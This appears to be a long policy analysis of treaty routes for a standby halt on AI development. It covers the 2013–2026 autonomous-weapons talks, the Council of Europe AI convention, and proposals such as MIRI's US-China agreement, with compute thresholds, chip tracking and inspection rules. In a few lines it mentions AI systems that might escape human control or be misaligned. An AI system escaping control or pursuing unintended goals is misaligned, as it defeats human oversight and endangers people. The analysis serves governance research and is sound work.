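States adopted some protocols to the weapons convention on the same day as the convention itself, and others 15 and 23 years later. The convention's form hardly changed over that time, so it cannot explain the difference in timing. Governments acted quickly where they already agreed, but took longer where military powers had something to lose.

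The opposite comparison keeps the problem the same and changes the form of the treaty. Landmines and cluster munitions were both covered in talks within the weapons convention, which never produced a ban, and both were banned by separate treaties. The framework, and especially its consensus rule, did hold back states that were ready to act. But the separate treaties were quicker partly because the main military powers stayed out, so the comparison does not show that a different form would have led those powers to accept limits sooner. Downs points out that more than a hundred states were ready to sign the mine ban without those powers, apparently because they thought further delay would do too much harm.

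Governments can still face delays when they write everything into one text. The test-ban treaty had no preliminary framework, and it is still not in force after thirty years.

A better study would record each government's position before states chose the form of the treaty. It would measure time from the start of talks, so that frameworks and single treaties had the same starting point, and it would include failed attempts. Without such a study, the clearest sign of delay caused by the treaty's form is the 35-month gap between the climate convention and the Berlin Mandate. The ozone negotiators had avoided a similar wait through their Vienna resolution. But the gap is less than a fifth of the time it took to reach Kyoto's first limits, and some of it might have passed anyway while governments waited for politics to change.

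## The attempt at a protocol on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

The 1980 weapons convention is a direct test of whether an existing framework helps governments set limits on AI. It has a procedure for adding protocols, and its 128 parties include the United States, China and the other leading AI powers. The parties agreed in 2013 to start discussing autonomous weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to draft a text on these weapons, but did not agree on whether it would be binding.

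### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. For example, a drone is autonomous if it searches an area for tanks and strikes any that its software recognises, but not if a pilot picks out the tank.

The convention's expert group took years to agree on a description of autonomous weapons. Its draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The version adopted in September 2026 excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. It would therefore not cover a missile fired at fixed coordinates.

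This description depends on what a weapon does, not on how sophisticated its software is. The US government had argued for that approach because advances in the field could make technical criteria obsolete. This problem would be harder to avoid in an AI halt. A ceiling on computing power is a technical criterion, and better training methods would let developers build more capable systems without exceeding it.

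### From informal meetings to a set of elements

The parties held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016. Their December 2016 review conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirm that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The principles are not binding and do not ban any weapon.

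The United States still opposed treaty talks in March 2023, when the State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin them. That November the parties asked the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair called this a "carefully crafted formula" in the Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. This wording allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to work on the same document, because its contents might be used in either a protocol or a voluntary code.

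The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the group's report says that states should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the length and area of an operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too readily.

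The ICRC complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles of the laws of war and had not agreed on any prohibition. A ban on weapons that behave unpredictably had wide support but was left out of the final text. States also did not decide whether to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

### What governments wanted from the review conference

The group's mandate ended with its report, so the parties had to decide what came next at their Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026.

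| Text | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-state proposal | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Peruvian chair's proposal | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| American proposal | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

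The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They argued that governments should settle their remaining disagreements in negotiations rather than repeat the same discussions. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the committee handling the subject, proposed a slower timetable on 23 October. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

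The United States argued in a paper of 4 November that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia also maintained that existing law covers these weapons, according to Jurist.

On 22 October, 50 states, including France and Germany, called for a strict negotiating mandate, but Britain did not join them, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. France and Germany's position by the end is less clear. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which also summarises the Guardian, lists both with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as resisting a binding law. But it also reports that European and NATO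 states supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, as were China and Iran. France and Germany may have wanted negotiations to begin while hoping for a softer result.

In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate, 66 of them parties to the convention. Midway through the conference, it counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That figure includes governments that had merely not ruled one out. Only about a dozen states backed the seven-state group's one-year deadline.

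### The dispute over observers

The conference nearly failed to discuss weapons. The European Union has attended the convention's meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia retaliated at two annual meetings on 12 and 13 November. Russia would accept an agenda only if observers spoke in a single segment at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also insisted that the whole segment stop if any party complained about a breach.

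Ireland called these terms a "prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States also objected. Both meetings ended without an agenda. When the review conference opened the following Monday, Russia blocked its agenda too (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026).

The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure but still negotiated the mandate, partly in private. The exclusion of several non-member states caused a protest on the last day, when Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, whereas American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept.

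### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

A clear majority backed the Peruvian proposal early in the week, but delegates then weakened it, as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By Thursday evening, all its main terms were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", although few delegates seemed to know what that would mean under a treaty that was already a framework.

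Supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions. They offered to accept a mix of binding and voluntary provisions, as long as states presumed that the text would become a protocol. They then dropped that condition. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft included a request for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer included the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. The conference ended shortly before five.

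In the final document, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, the parties endorse the September elements and ask the expert group to turn them into an instrument. The group will meet for ten days in 2027, from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and for another ten in 2028. It must consider how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and whether states need to develop that law further. In its report to the parties' 2028 meeting, the group must recommend a legal form, including whether to adopt the text as a binding protocol. It must adopt the report by consensus.

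### Drafting before deciding on legal force

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, because the experts now have to write the instrument itself and have two years instead of three. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty (ABC News 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

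The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Before the conference, it had said that a mandate without a specified outcome would waste resources and that states should reject it. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

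Drafting the text before deciding whether it will be binding keeps governments opposed to a treaty in the talks, and some may accept a legal duty once they have seen its exact wording. Supporters could also take a finished draft elsewhere if the convention failed to adopt it. But drafters who fear that a clause may become binding are likely to bargain over it as if it will, so the result could be a text that is both weak and voluntary.

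The critics have the stronger case on timing, because the 2023 mandate had already left the same question open. The parties have now postponed that question until 2028, when any one of them will still be able to block a protocol. The Berlin Mandate on climate also left the form open, but it required a legal instrument and set a deadline. If the parties adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons in late 2028, and it took about three years to enter into force as earlier ones did, it would become law around the end of 2031, 18 years after they agreed to start talking.

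### The General Assembly and a separate treaty

The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour. In 2025 the Assembly called on the convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee went further and urged them to "advance to negotiations", by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. These votes showed how isolated the opponents were but could not change how the convention takes decisions.

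A majority in the Assembly could instead call a conference to negotiate a separate treaty, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway and other countries to prepare a process outside the convention, modelled on those that led to the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions and nuclear treaties, says governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

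The main objection to a separate treaty is that it might leave out the countries with the most advanced weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. Japan told the UN in 2024 that rules on autonomous weapons could be effective only if all the relevant states took part, including those with the most advanced technology. A protocol under the convention would not solve this problem, since it would bind only the states that accepted it. But supporters hope that a separate treaty would discourage autonomous weapons even in states that stay out, and the American and Russian resistance suggests that those governments take that possibility seriously.

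### What carries over to an AI halt

The autonomous weapons talks had much of what advocates of an AI framework hope to create in advance, including a treaty in force, a secretariat, regular meetings and an expert group. The majority still could not overcome a determined objector. A framework convention on AI that required consensus would have the same weakness, in procedural decisions as well as in a decision to halt. Russia used a dispute over speeches about Ukraine to block an agenda, and a government that wanted to prevent a halt could use any unrelated grievance in the same way.

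The American preference for rules that governments can revise and apply quickly would also come up in talks on a halt. A voluntary halt would start sooner than a binding one, but each country would have less assurance that its rivals had stopped.

In other ways the two problems are different. The Geneva talks concern how armies use certain weapons, while a halt would restrict the development of general AI systems, whatever their purpose. Armies are already using autonomous functions in war and expect an advantage from them. Opponents of a weapons protocol can also argue that the laws of war are sufficient, but no comparable body of international law governs the training of AI systems. An inspector looking at a drone may be unable to tell whether its software will wait for a person's approval, whereas the largest training runs need big data centres, which are much harder to hide.

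The Associated Press's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) calls the result the latest failure to set guardrails for AI, at a time when some experts warn that systems could escape human control. That danger might make a halt easier to agree on than limits on autonomous weapons, because a government that gives up such weapons worries mainly that its enemies will keep them. If a government believed its own AI developers might lose control of a system, it would have a reason to stop them even if it distrusted its rivals, much as the United States accepted the ban on blinding lasers partly to protect its own soldiers.

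## Proposals for a framework convention on AI, 2024 to 2026

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. States could not easily add a protocol to it that halts AI development. Researchers have proposed a broader convention, and since September 2026 several governments have asked for something similar. Other researchers propose that the United States and China agree on limits directly, without a general treaty first.

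### The Council of Europe's convention

The preamble to the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2024) recognises the treaty's "framework character" and allows for further instruments on specific issues. Each party must ensure that activities involving AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This includes protecting privacy and equality, and giving people a way to complain if an AI system violates their rights. A conference of the parties will review how the treaty is working.

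These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For all other companies, each government chooses between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles, and Ukraine chose the other measures. A government can change its choice at any time.

Article 3 also contains broad exceptions. National defence is outside the treaty, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The treaty also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

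The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In late October 2026, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories, including Britain, Japan and the United States, but only one ratification, by the European Union. The Council of Europe (2026) dates that ratification to 15 May. The Union is not a Council of Europe member, so its ratification does not count towards the required three. Even if the other four ratifications had arrived in early December 2026, the treaty would not have taken effect until April 2027, more than two and a half years after it opened for signature.

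### Why it could not easily carry a halt

A halt would mainly stop training runs, which take place before a system is available for use, and the treaty leaves out most of that work. The European Union's declaration on companies similarly covers those "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems. Article 16 of the treaty comes closest to a halt. It requires each party to assess for itself whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but this assessment does not extend to development.

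Governments could try to remove the exceptions, but under the convention's final clauses (Council of Europe, 2024), an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. The Doha Amendment needed acceptance from only three-quarters of the parties to the Kyoto Protocol, and that still took almost eight years. Governments could instead write a supplementary treaty with its own scope, but they would first have to agree on a procedure, because the convention has no equivalent of the climate convention's article on adopting protocols.

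Membership is a harder problem. China did not help draft the convention and has not signed it, and it could join only if every existing party agreed. Villalobos and Maas expect many other states to stay out because they had little part in the negotiations. They cite the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention, which India had still not signed in 2024, partly for the same reason. They also argue that most of the AI convention's duties repeat existing international rules.

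A party can leave the convention on little more than three months' notice, compared with a year under the climate convention. A government that expected a halt might be able to leave before it began.

### A convention with nine protocols

The most detailed plan for a broader treaty is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. It proposes a convention with three aims and suggests nine protocols that could follow.

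| Aim | Possible protocols |
|---|---|
| Share the benefits of AI | Access to safe AI tools and skills; AI for global public goods; sharing of productivity gains |
| Reduce global risks | Public safety; concentration of power; manipulation by AI; military use |
| Make decisions together | Decisions on AI developments that affect everyone; global reflection on human-level and sentient AI |

The convention would set up little more than a conference of the parties. States would create other institutions through the protocols, so that disputes over those institutions did not delay the first treaty. The protocol on public safety would be an early priority, because the harm could be catastrophic and might be only a few years away. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also expect governments to agree more easily on avoiding disaster than on some of the other subjects.

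The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by their risk to the world.

| Assessed risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common international restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets global standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until safety measures lower the risk |

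The highest tier would work much like a standby halt. States would accept the ban when they joined, but it would have no effect until someone proposed a system in that tier. The tier might stay empty if AI advanced slowly and safety research went well. If AI advanced quickly and nobody knew how to control it, the ban would apply to the most powerful systems, and even the joint laboratory would not train them.

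A scientific commission would assess the risks, and a political council would decide how much risk to tolerate. For comparison, Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that nuclear plants must typically keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. If scientists disagreed, regulators would rely on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. For example, if the council would tolerate a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe and estimates for a planned system ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred, the ban would apply. This rule would give developers a reason to pay for better risk assessment, but governments would probably fight over which estimates were reasonable.

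The plan also includes an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, and a body to settle disputes. Many of the methods these institutions would need do not exist yet. Cass-Beggs and colleagues concede that the science of assessing AI risks is in its infancy, that much of the technology for detecting how people use computing power is not ready, and that it may be impossible to prove an unprecedented technology safe. They also do not specify how the council would vote, although in the weapons convention the voting rule determined whether a majority could act.

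### Prohibitions in the convention itself

Villalobos and Maas also want a convention that covers most AI issues, but they think one with only general duties could be ineffective. They recommend a hybrid, like the Basel Convention, that adds strict rules wherever states already agree. The convention could prohibit highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, might be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), or could easily be misused. An international institution would check compliance from the start. If governments would not accept full verification, they could begin with a basic system and let the conference of the parties expand it without a new protocol.

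The convention would also list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps within set periods. To encourage states to join and comply, it could reserve access to members' markets, or to some of the benefits of AI, for states that follow the rules.

Villalobos and Maas argue for one broad treaty partly because separate treaties might conflict. The United States and its allies could write an agreement on the safety of AI models that protected their lead, while China and countries in the Global South wrote another that emphasised sharing the benefits. A single convention could include general duties on both subjects and leave the details for later. Villalobos and Maas also warn that a detailed treaty written under pressure could lock in poor rules for decades, because treaties are hard to amend.

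The hybrid depends on how much states already agree. Villalobos and Maas cite the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolutions on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and a growing view among governments and experts that some types or uses of AI should be illegal. These fall well short of agreement on which systems no one may build. In November 2026, governments could not agree even to mention prohibitions in the mandate for talks on autonomous weapons, a much narrower subject.

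A duty to negotiate by a set date would help most with delays like the almost three-year wait before talks on the Kyoto Protocol began. It could not make governments agree, as when WHO members missed their own May 2026 deadline for the annex to the Pandemic Agreement.

### Governments take up the idea

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that governments should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that Balakrishnan also suggested a new institution with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Telecommunication Union. The Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, similarly called for a common legal framework.

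In the same speech, Balakrishnan said it was "too late to call for a halt" because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies with leading models. That comment was about halting now, not preparing to halt later. Balakrishnan compared safeguards to a car's brakes and wanted ways to intervene when autonomous systems misbehave, so a standby halt could fit in such a convention. But rivalry and money would also hinder a later halt, and the financial incentives could be larger by then.

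That week, the European Union and over twenty countries, including Singapore, signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway. It calls for governments to replace companies' self-regulation with binding international oversight of the most advanced models.

In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop an inclusive global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). If the framework were a treaty, a year would be quick even for a general text, since the climate convention took almost seventeen months.

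Britain followed on 30 November, when the prime minister's office announced that the country would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, the reporting of risks and incidents, and independent checks. A compact could be a treaty or a voluntary statement.

As reported, none of these initiatives includes a halt. Most of the governments behind them have no leading AI developer, so the response of the United States and China matters more than the number of supporters.

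The American government sees no need for global controls, while China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China has not yet had to give anything up for this position, because no government has presented it with a binding text. When the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted in October to urge negotiations on autonomous weapons, China abstained. Balakrishnan also doubted that China would slow down. The minister thinks China believes that missing the industrial revolution led to a century of humiliation, and that it does not intend to miss the next such revolution.

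The United States and China are discussing AI but remain far apart. Concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for President Trump's September meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the two governments had just held a dialogue on AI, even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a growing gap between them, and ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each regards the other as the problem.

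### A direct agreement between the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, wants those two countries to lead a much more specific agreement. The agreement is meant to keep developers from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until they can do so safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers are not on track to make such systems safe. Their agreement would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but would let people keep using existing systems.

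The agreement limits the total number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a system.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low compared with the computation used to train two models that anyone could download in 2025. By the estimates Scher and colleagues use, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the limit allows, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many.

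Enforcing the limits requires knowing where the world's AI chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to assemble more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 500 trillion operations a second, they would take about four years to reach the upper limit and about two weeks to reach the lower one. A small hidden cluster could therefore do some training without the required approval, but it would be too slow for a prohibited run.

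A fixed limit would weaken over time. Better algorithms have cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year. After four years at that rate, a developer could achieve with about 1.2 × 10²² operations what had taken 10²⁴ at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could check compliance partly by interviewing them. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

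The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that could change the limits without a long wait for ratifications like the one that delayed the Doha Amendment. The council would stay small so that it could act quickly. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure from sanctions. If a state refused to join and tried to build superintelligence, members could go beyond sanctions and disrupt the work.

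Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept this. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter ones as political support grows, as states have often done in arms control. They argue against waiting for a clear sign of danger before halting, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. The drawbacks they list include giving up useful technology and the American lead in AI, exposing sensitive information to inspectors, and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse.

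### What a general convention would gain or waste

Supporters of a general convention think two countries should not decide for everyone. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that a small, unrepresentative group in rich countries is already making choices that put people everywhere at risk. Balakrishnan said a lasting arrangement must give every state a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models. Villalobos and Maas raise a practical concern that countries that feel excluded from one agreement may write a competing one.

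The main argument for a direct agreement is that it would avoid delay. Scher and colleagues argue that delay lets chips spread and gives governments more opportunity to build secret facilities, which would make any later halt harder to verify. By that reasoning, years spent on general principles could leave states less able to verify limits by the time they negotiated them. Each additional state with a say over the limits would also make them harder to change.

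The two sides also disagree about what the rules should allow. Under the four-tier protocol, companies with a licence could build some higher-risk systems, and the joint laboratory could build more dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues oppose relying on such arrangements because they think nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

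The proposals differ on membership mainly in the order in which countries join. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group adopt the safety protocol first, and Scher and colleagues want nearly every country in their coalition eventually. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in other countries would probably catch up in a couple of years. The United States and China could therefore begin alone, but they would need other countries to cooperate fairly soon. Those countries would then have to accept rules they had not helped write, which is partly why India stayed out of the cybercrime convention.

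## How a standby halt protocol could be written

Two published draft treaties contain most of the clauses a standby halt protocol would need, but both would stop AI development soon after they entered into force. One is the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, and the other is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both set their main limit on training runs at 10²⁴ operations. The notes to the *Tentative Draft* acknowledge that governments might prefer steps that only keep open the option of a halt, but advise against this because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". A standby protocol could borrow the monitoring rules from these drafts, but it would have to adapt most of its rules on waiting and activation from treaties on other subjects.

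### Four legal routes

| Route | Who must stop on the day of the trigger | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol ratified now, with a stop that waits for a trigger | Every state that has ratified, if the protocol is in force | Proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues for the most dangerous systems |
| Protocol adopted now and ratified later | Nobody | Inferred from the test-ban treaty |
| Convention with a limit that its conference can tighten | Every party, including those that voted against, once the decision takes effect | Ozone adjustments; a faster version is in the If Anyone Builds It draft |
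| Provisional application from signature | Signatories that agreed to it and have not withdrawn their agreement | Inferred from the law of treaties |

Ratifying the protocol in advance commits states most firmly, because no parliament has to vote again in the emergency. The ban on systems of unacceptable risk that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose would work this way.

If governments adopted a protocol but put off ratifying it, its signatories would only have to avoid defeating its purpose. Starting an enormous training run would arguably defeat that purpose, but a government could say that it had not yet agreed to stop. Bringing the protocol into force could then take about three years, as it did for the later weapons protocols.

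The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten existing limits without ratification. For the conference of an AI convention to do the same, it would need a limit to tighten, so the convention could start with a ceiling that nobody reaches, such as 10³⁰ operations. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports figures from the research group Epoch AI which imply that the world had AI chips equal to about 44 million Nvidia H100s in July 2026. If each H100 equivalent performed 500 trillion operations a second, together they would take about 17 months to reach that ceiling. When the trigger came, the conference could lower the ceiling to 10²⁴ operations.

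Ozone adjustments take seven to ten months to come into effect, which would be too slow. The If Anyone Builds It draft lets the head of its proposed agency change the training limit immediately, for thirty days. A 15-member council would then decide whether to keep the change, by majority vote if it could not reach consensus within 24 hours. The council needs ten members for a quorum, so as few as six governments could lower the limit for every party. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto.

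The agreement by Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China more protection. Its council, which would at first consist of those two countries, could veto changes to the limits and would decide on amendments by consensus. That makes it easier for them to join, but either could also stop the other from tightening the rules.

Provisional application is a poor basis for the halt itself, because any signatory could end it by giving notice. It might be more useful for starting chip reporting while states are still ratifying the protocol.

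The routes can also be combined. A ratified protocol could contain a limit that its members can tighten by vote as better training methods make a fixed ceiling less effective. They would still have to agree to that voting rule before the emergency.

### What has to operate from the start

Most of a standby protocol's duties would have to apply from the day it entered into force.

| Duty | When it applies | Basis |
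|---|---|---|
| Declare large groups of AI chips | From the start | Both drafts |
| Track new chips from the factory | From the start | Both drafts |
| Report training runs above 10²² operations | From the start | Both drafts |
| Admit inspectors and pay for a secretariat | From the start | Both drafts |
| Pass national laws that let the government stop a run | From the start | Inferred from the EU's temporary protection rules |
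| Stop training above 10²⁴ operations | After the trigger | In both drafts, but without a trigger |
| Stop research that makes general AI more capable | After the trigger | In both drafts, but without a trigger |

Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path on which the United States and China also begin with monitoring. The two governments would exchange confidential information about their data centres, notify each other of major training runs, and test their verification methods before any limit took effect.

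If governments instead activated a halt with none of this in place, inspectors would first have to find the chips. According to Liang, more than 60 very large data centres, built or under construction, have capacity equal to about 27 percent of the AI computing power now deployed. Inspectors could visit all of them and still have most of the world's chips to find. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

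Trade records would not fill the gap, because they omit smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing, since the same chips can train a new system or run an existing one. The drafts suggest using cameras, measuring power use, and rerunning declared work to check the declaration. Another method is to connect chips with slow cables, which are fast enough to run a system but not to train one with 2025 methods. If inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing, the draft by Scher and colleagues requires the owner to switch them off.

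Without monitoring in place, governments would have to trust one another or shut down AI services that people use every day. Even then, inspectors could verify a shutdown only at the sites they had found. Having to shut services down would also make governments more reluctant to activate the halt.

Another advantage of starting early is that inspectors can follow a new chip from the factory much more easily than they can find an old one. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that continued and old chips stayed in use, inspectors who tracked all new chips would know the origin of about three-quarters of that capacity after 14 months and about 90 percent after two years.

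Both drafts also allow challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. They cap these at 20 a year in each country, so the inspections could expose a hidden site but not replace permanent monitoring of known ones. Scher and colleagues require consensus on the council for each inspection, which would apparently let the United States or China block one on its own territory. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires a majority vote, which is better suited to a halt, although those two governments would find it harder to accept.

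The test-ban treaty's monitoring network operates even though the treaty is not in force, but there are no on-site inspections. AI monitoring would depend much more than test-ban monitoring on access to buildings, which is a strong reason to bring the protocol into force before the trigger.

### A threshold weighted by computing power

Negotiators could require ratification by states that together hold a set share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that since 2022 about 72 percent of that power had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. A country could block the protocol by not ratifying it if the others together held less than the required share.

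| Required share of computing power | Who can block entry into force |
|---|---|
| 18 percent or less | Neither country, even if both stay out |
| Over 18 and up to 28 percent | The United States and China together |
| Over 28 and up to 90 percent | The United States alone |
| Over 90 percent | The United States or China alone |

The protocol could be set to enter into force once twenty states that together hold two-thirds of the world's computing power have joined. If the United States stayed out, the others would have at most 28 percent, and the protocol would never enter into force. If China stayed out, the United States could meet the required share by itself, and the other nineteen members could be countries with no AI industry. The halt would then bind American developers but not Chinese ones, which the US Senate would be very unlikely to accept.

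Under a 25 percent rule, the protocol could enter into force without the United States, but only if China and most of the other holders of AI chips joined. It would then not cover the country with nearly three-quarters of the computing power. Russia could block the Kyoto Protocol partly because other countries had refused to join, whereas the United States could block this protocol on its own under almost any demanding rule.

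The percentage at which China gains a veto also depends on what negotiators decide to count.

| Measure | China's share | China has a veto above |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | About 18 percent | 82 percent |
| Performance of chip clusters, May 2025 | 15 percent | 85 percent |
| Computing power by country since 2022 | About 10 percent | 90 percent |
| Computing power by owner, end of 2025 | Just over 5 percent | Just under 95 percent |

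The chip count appears in a news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which explains that China relies more on weaker chips. The cluster figure is an older estimate from Epoch AI. The lowest share, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, leaves out smuggled chips. Location matters more than ownership for a halt, because the country where a data centre stands has to let inspectors in.

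Shares would also become outdated quickly. If negotiators fixed each country's share at adoption, as they did in Kyoto, and ratification took three years, the chips they had counted would make up less than 3 percent of the world's computing power by the end of ratification, at the current rate of growth. The American share of new computing power had already reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 何, so countries' shares might not stay similar as the total grew.

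A more basic problem is that a country could break the halt with a small share of the world's AI computing power. A thousandth would be about 44,000 H100-equivalents, and if the country could use them all for one run, it would pass 10²⁴ operations in about half a day. The weighted threshold measures how much of the industry has agreed to stop, not whether the states outside could still build a dangerous system.

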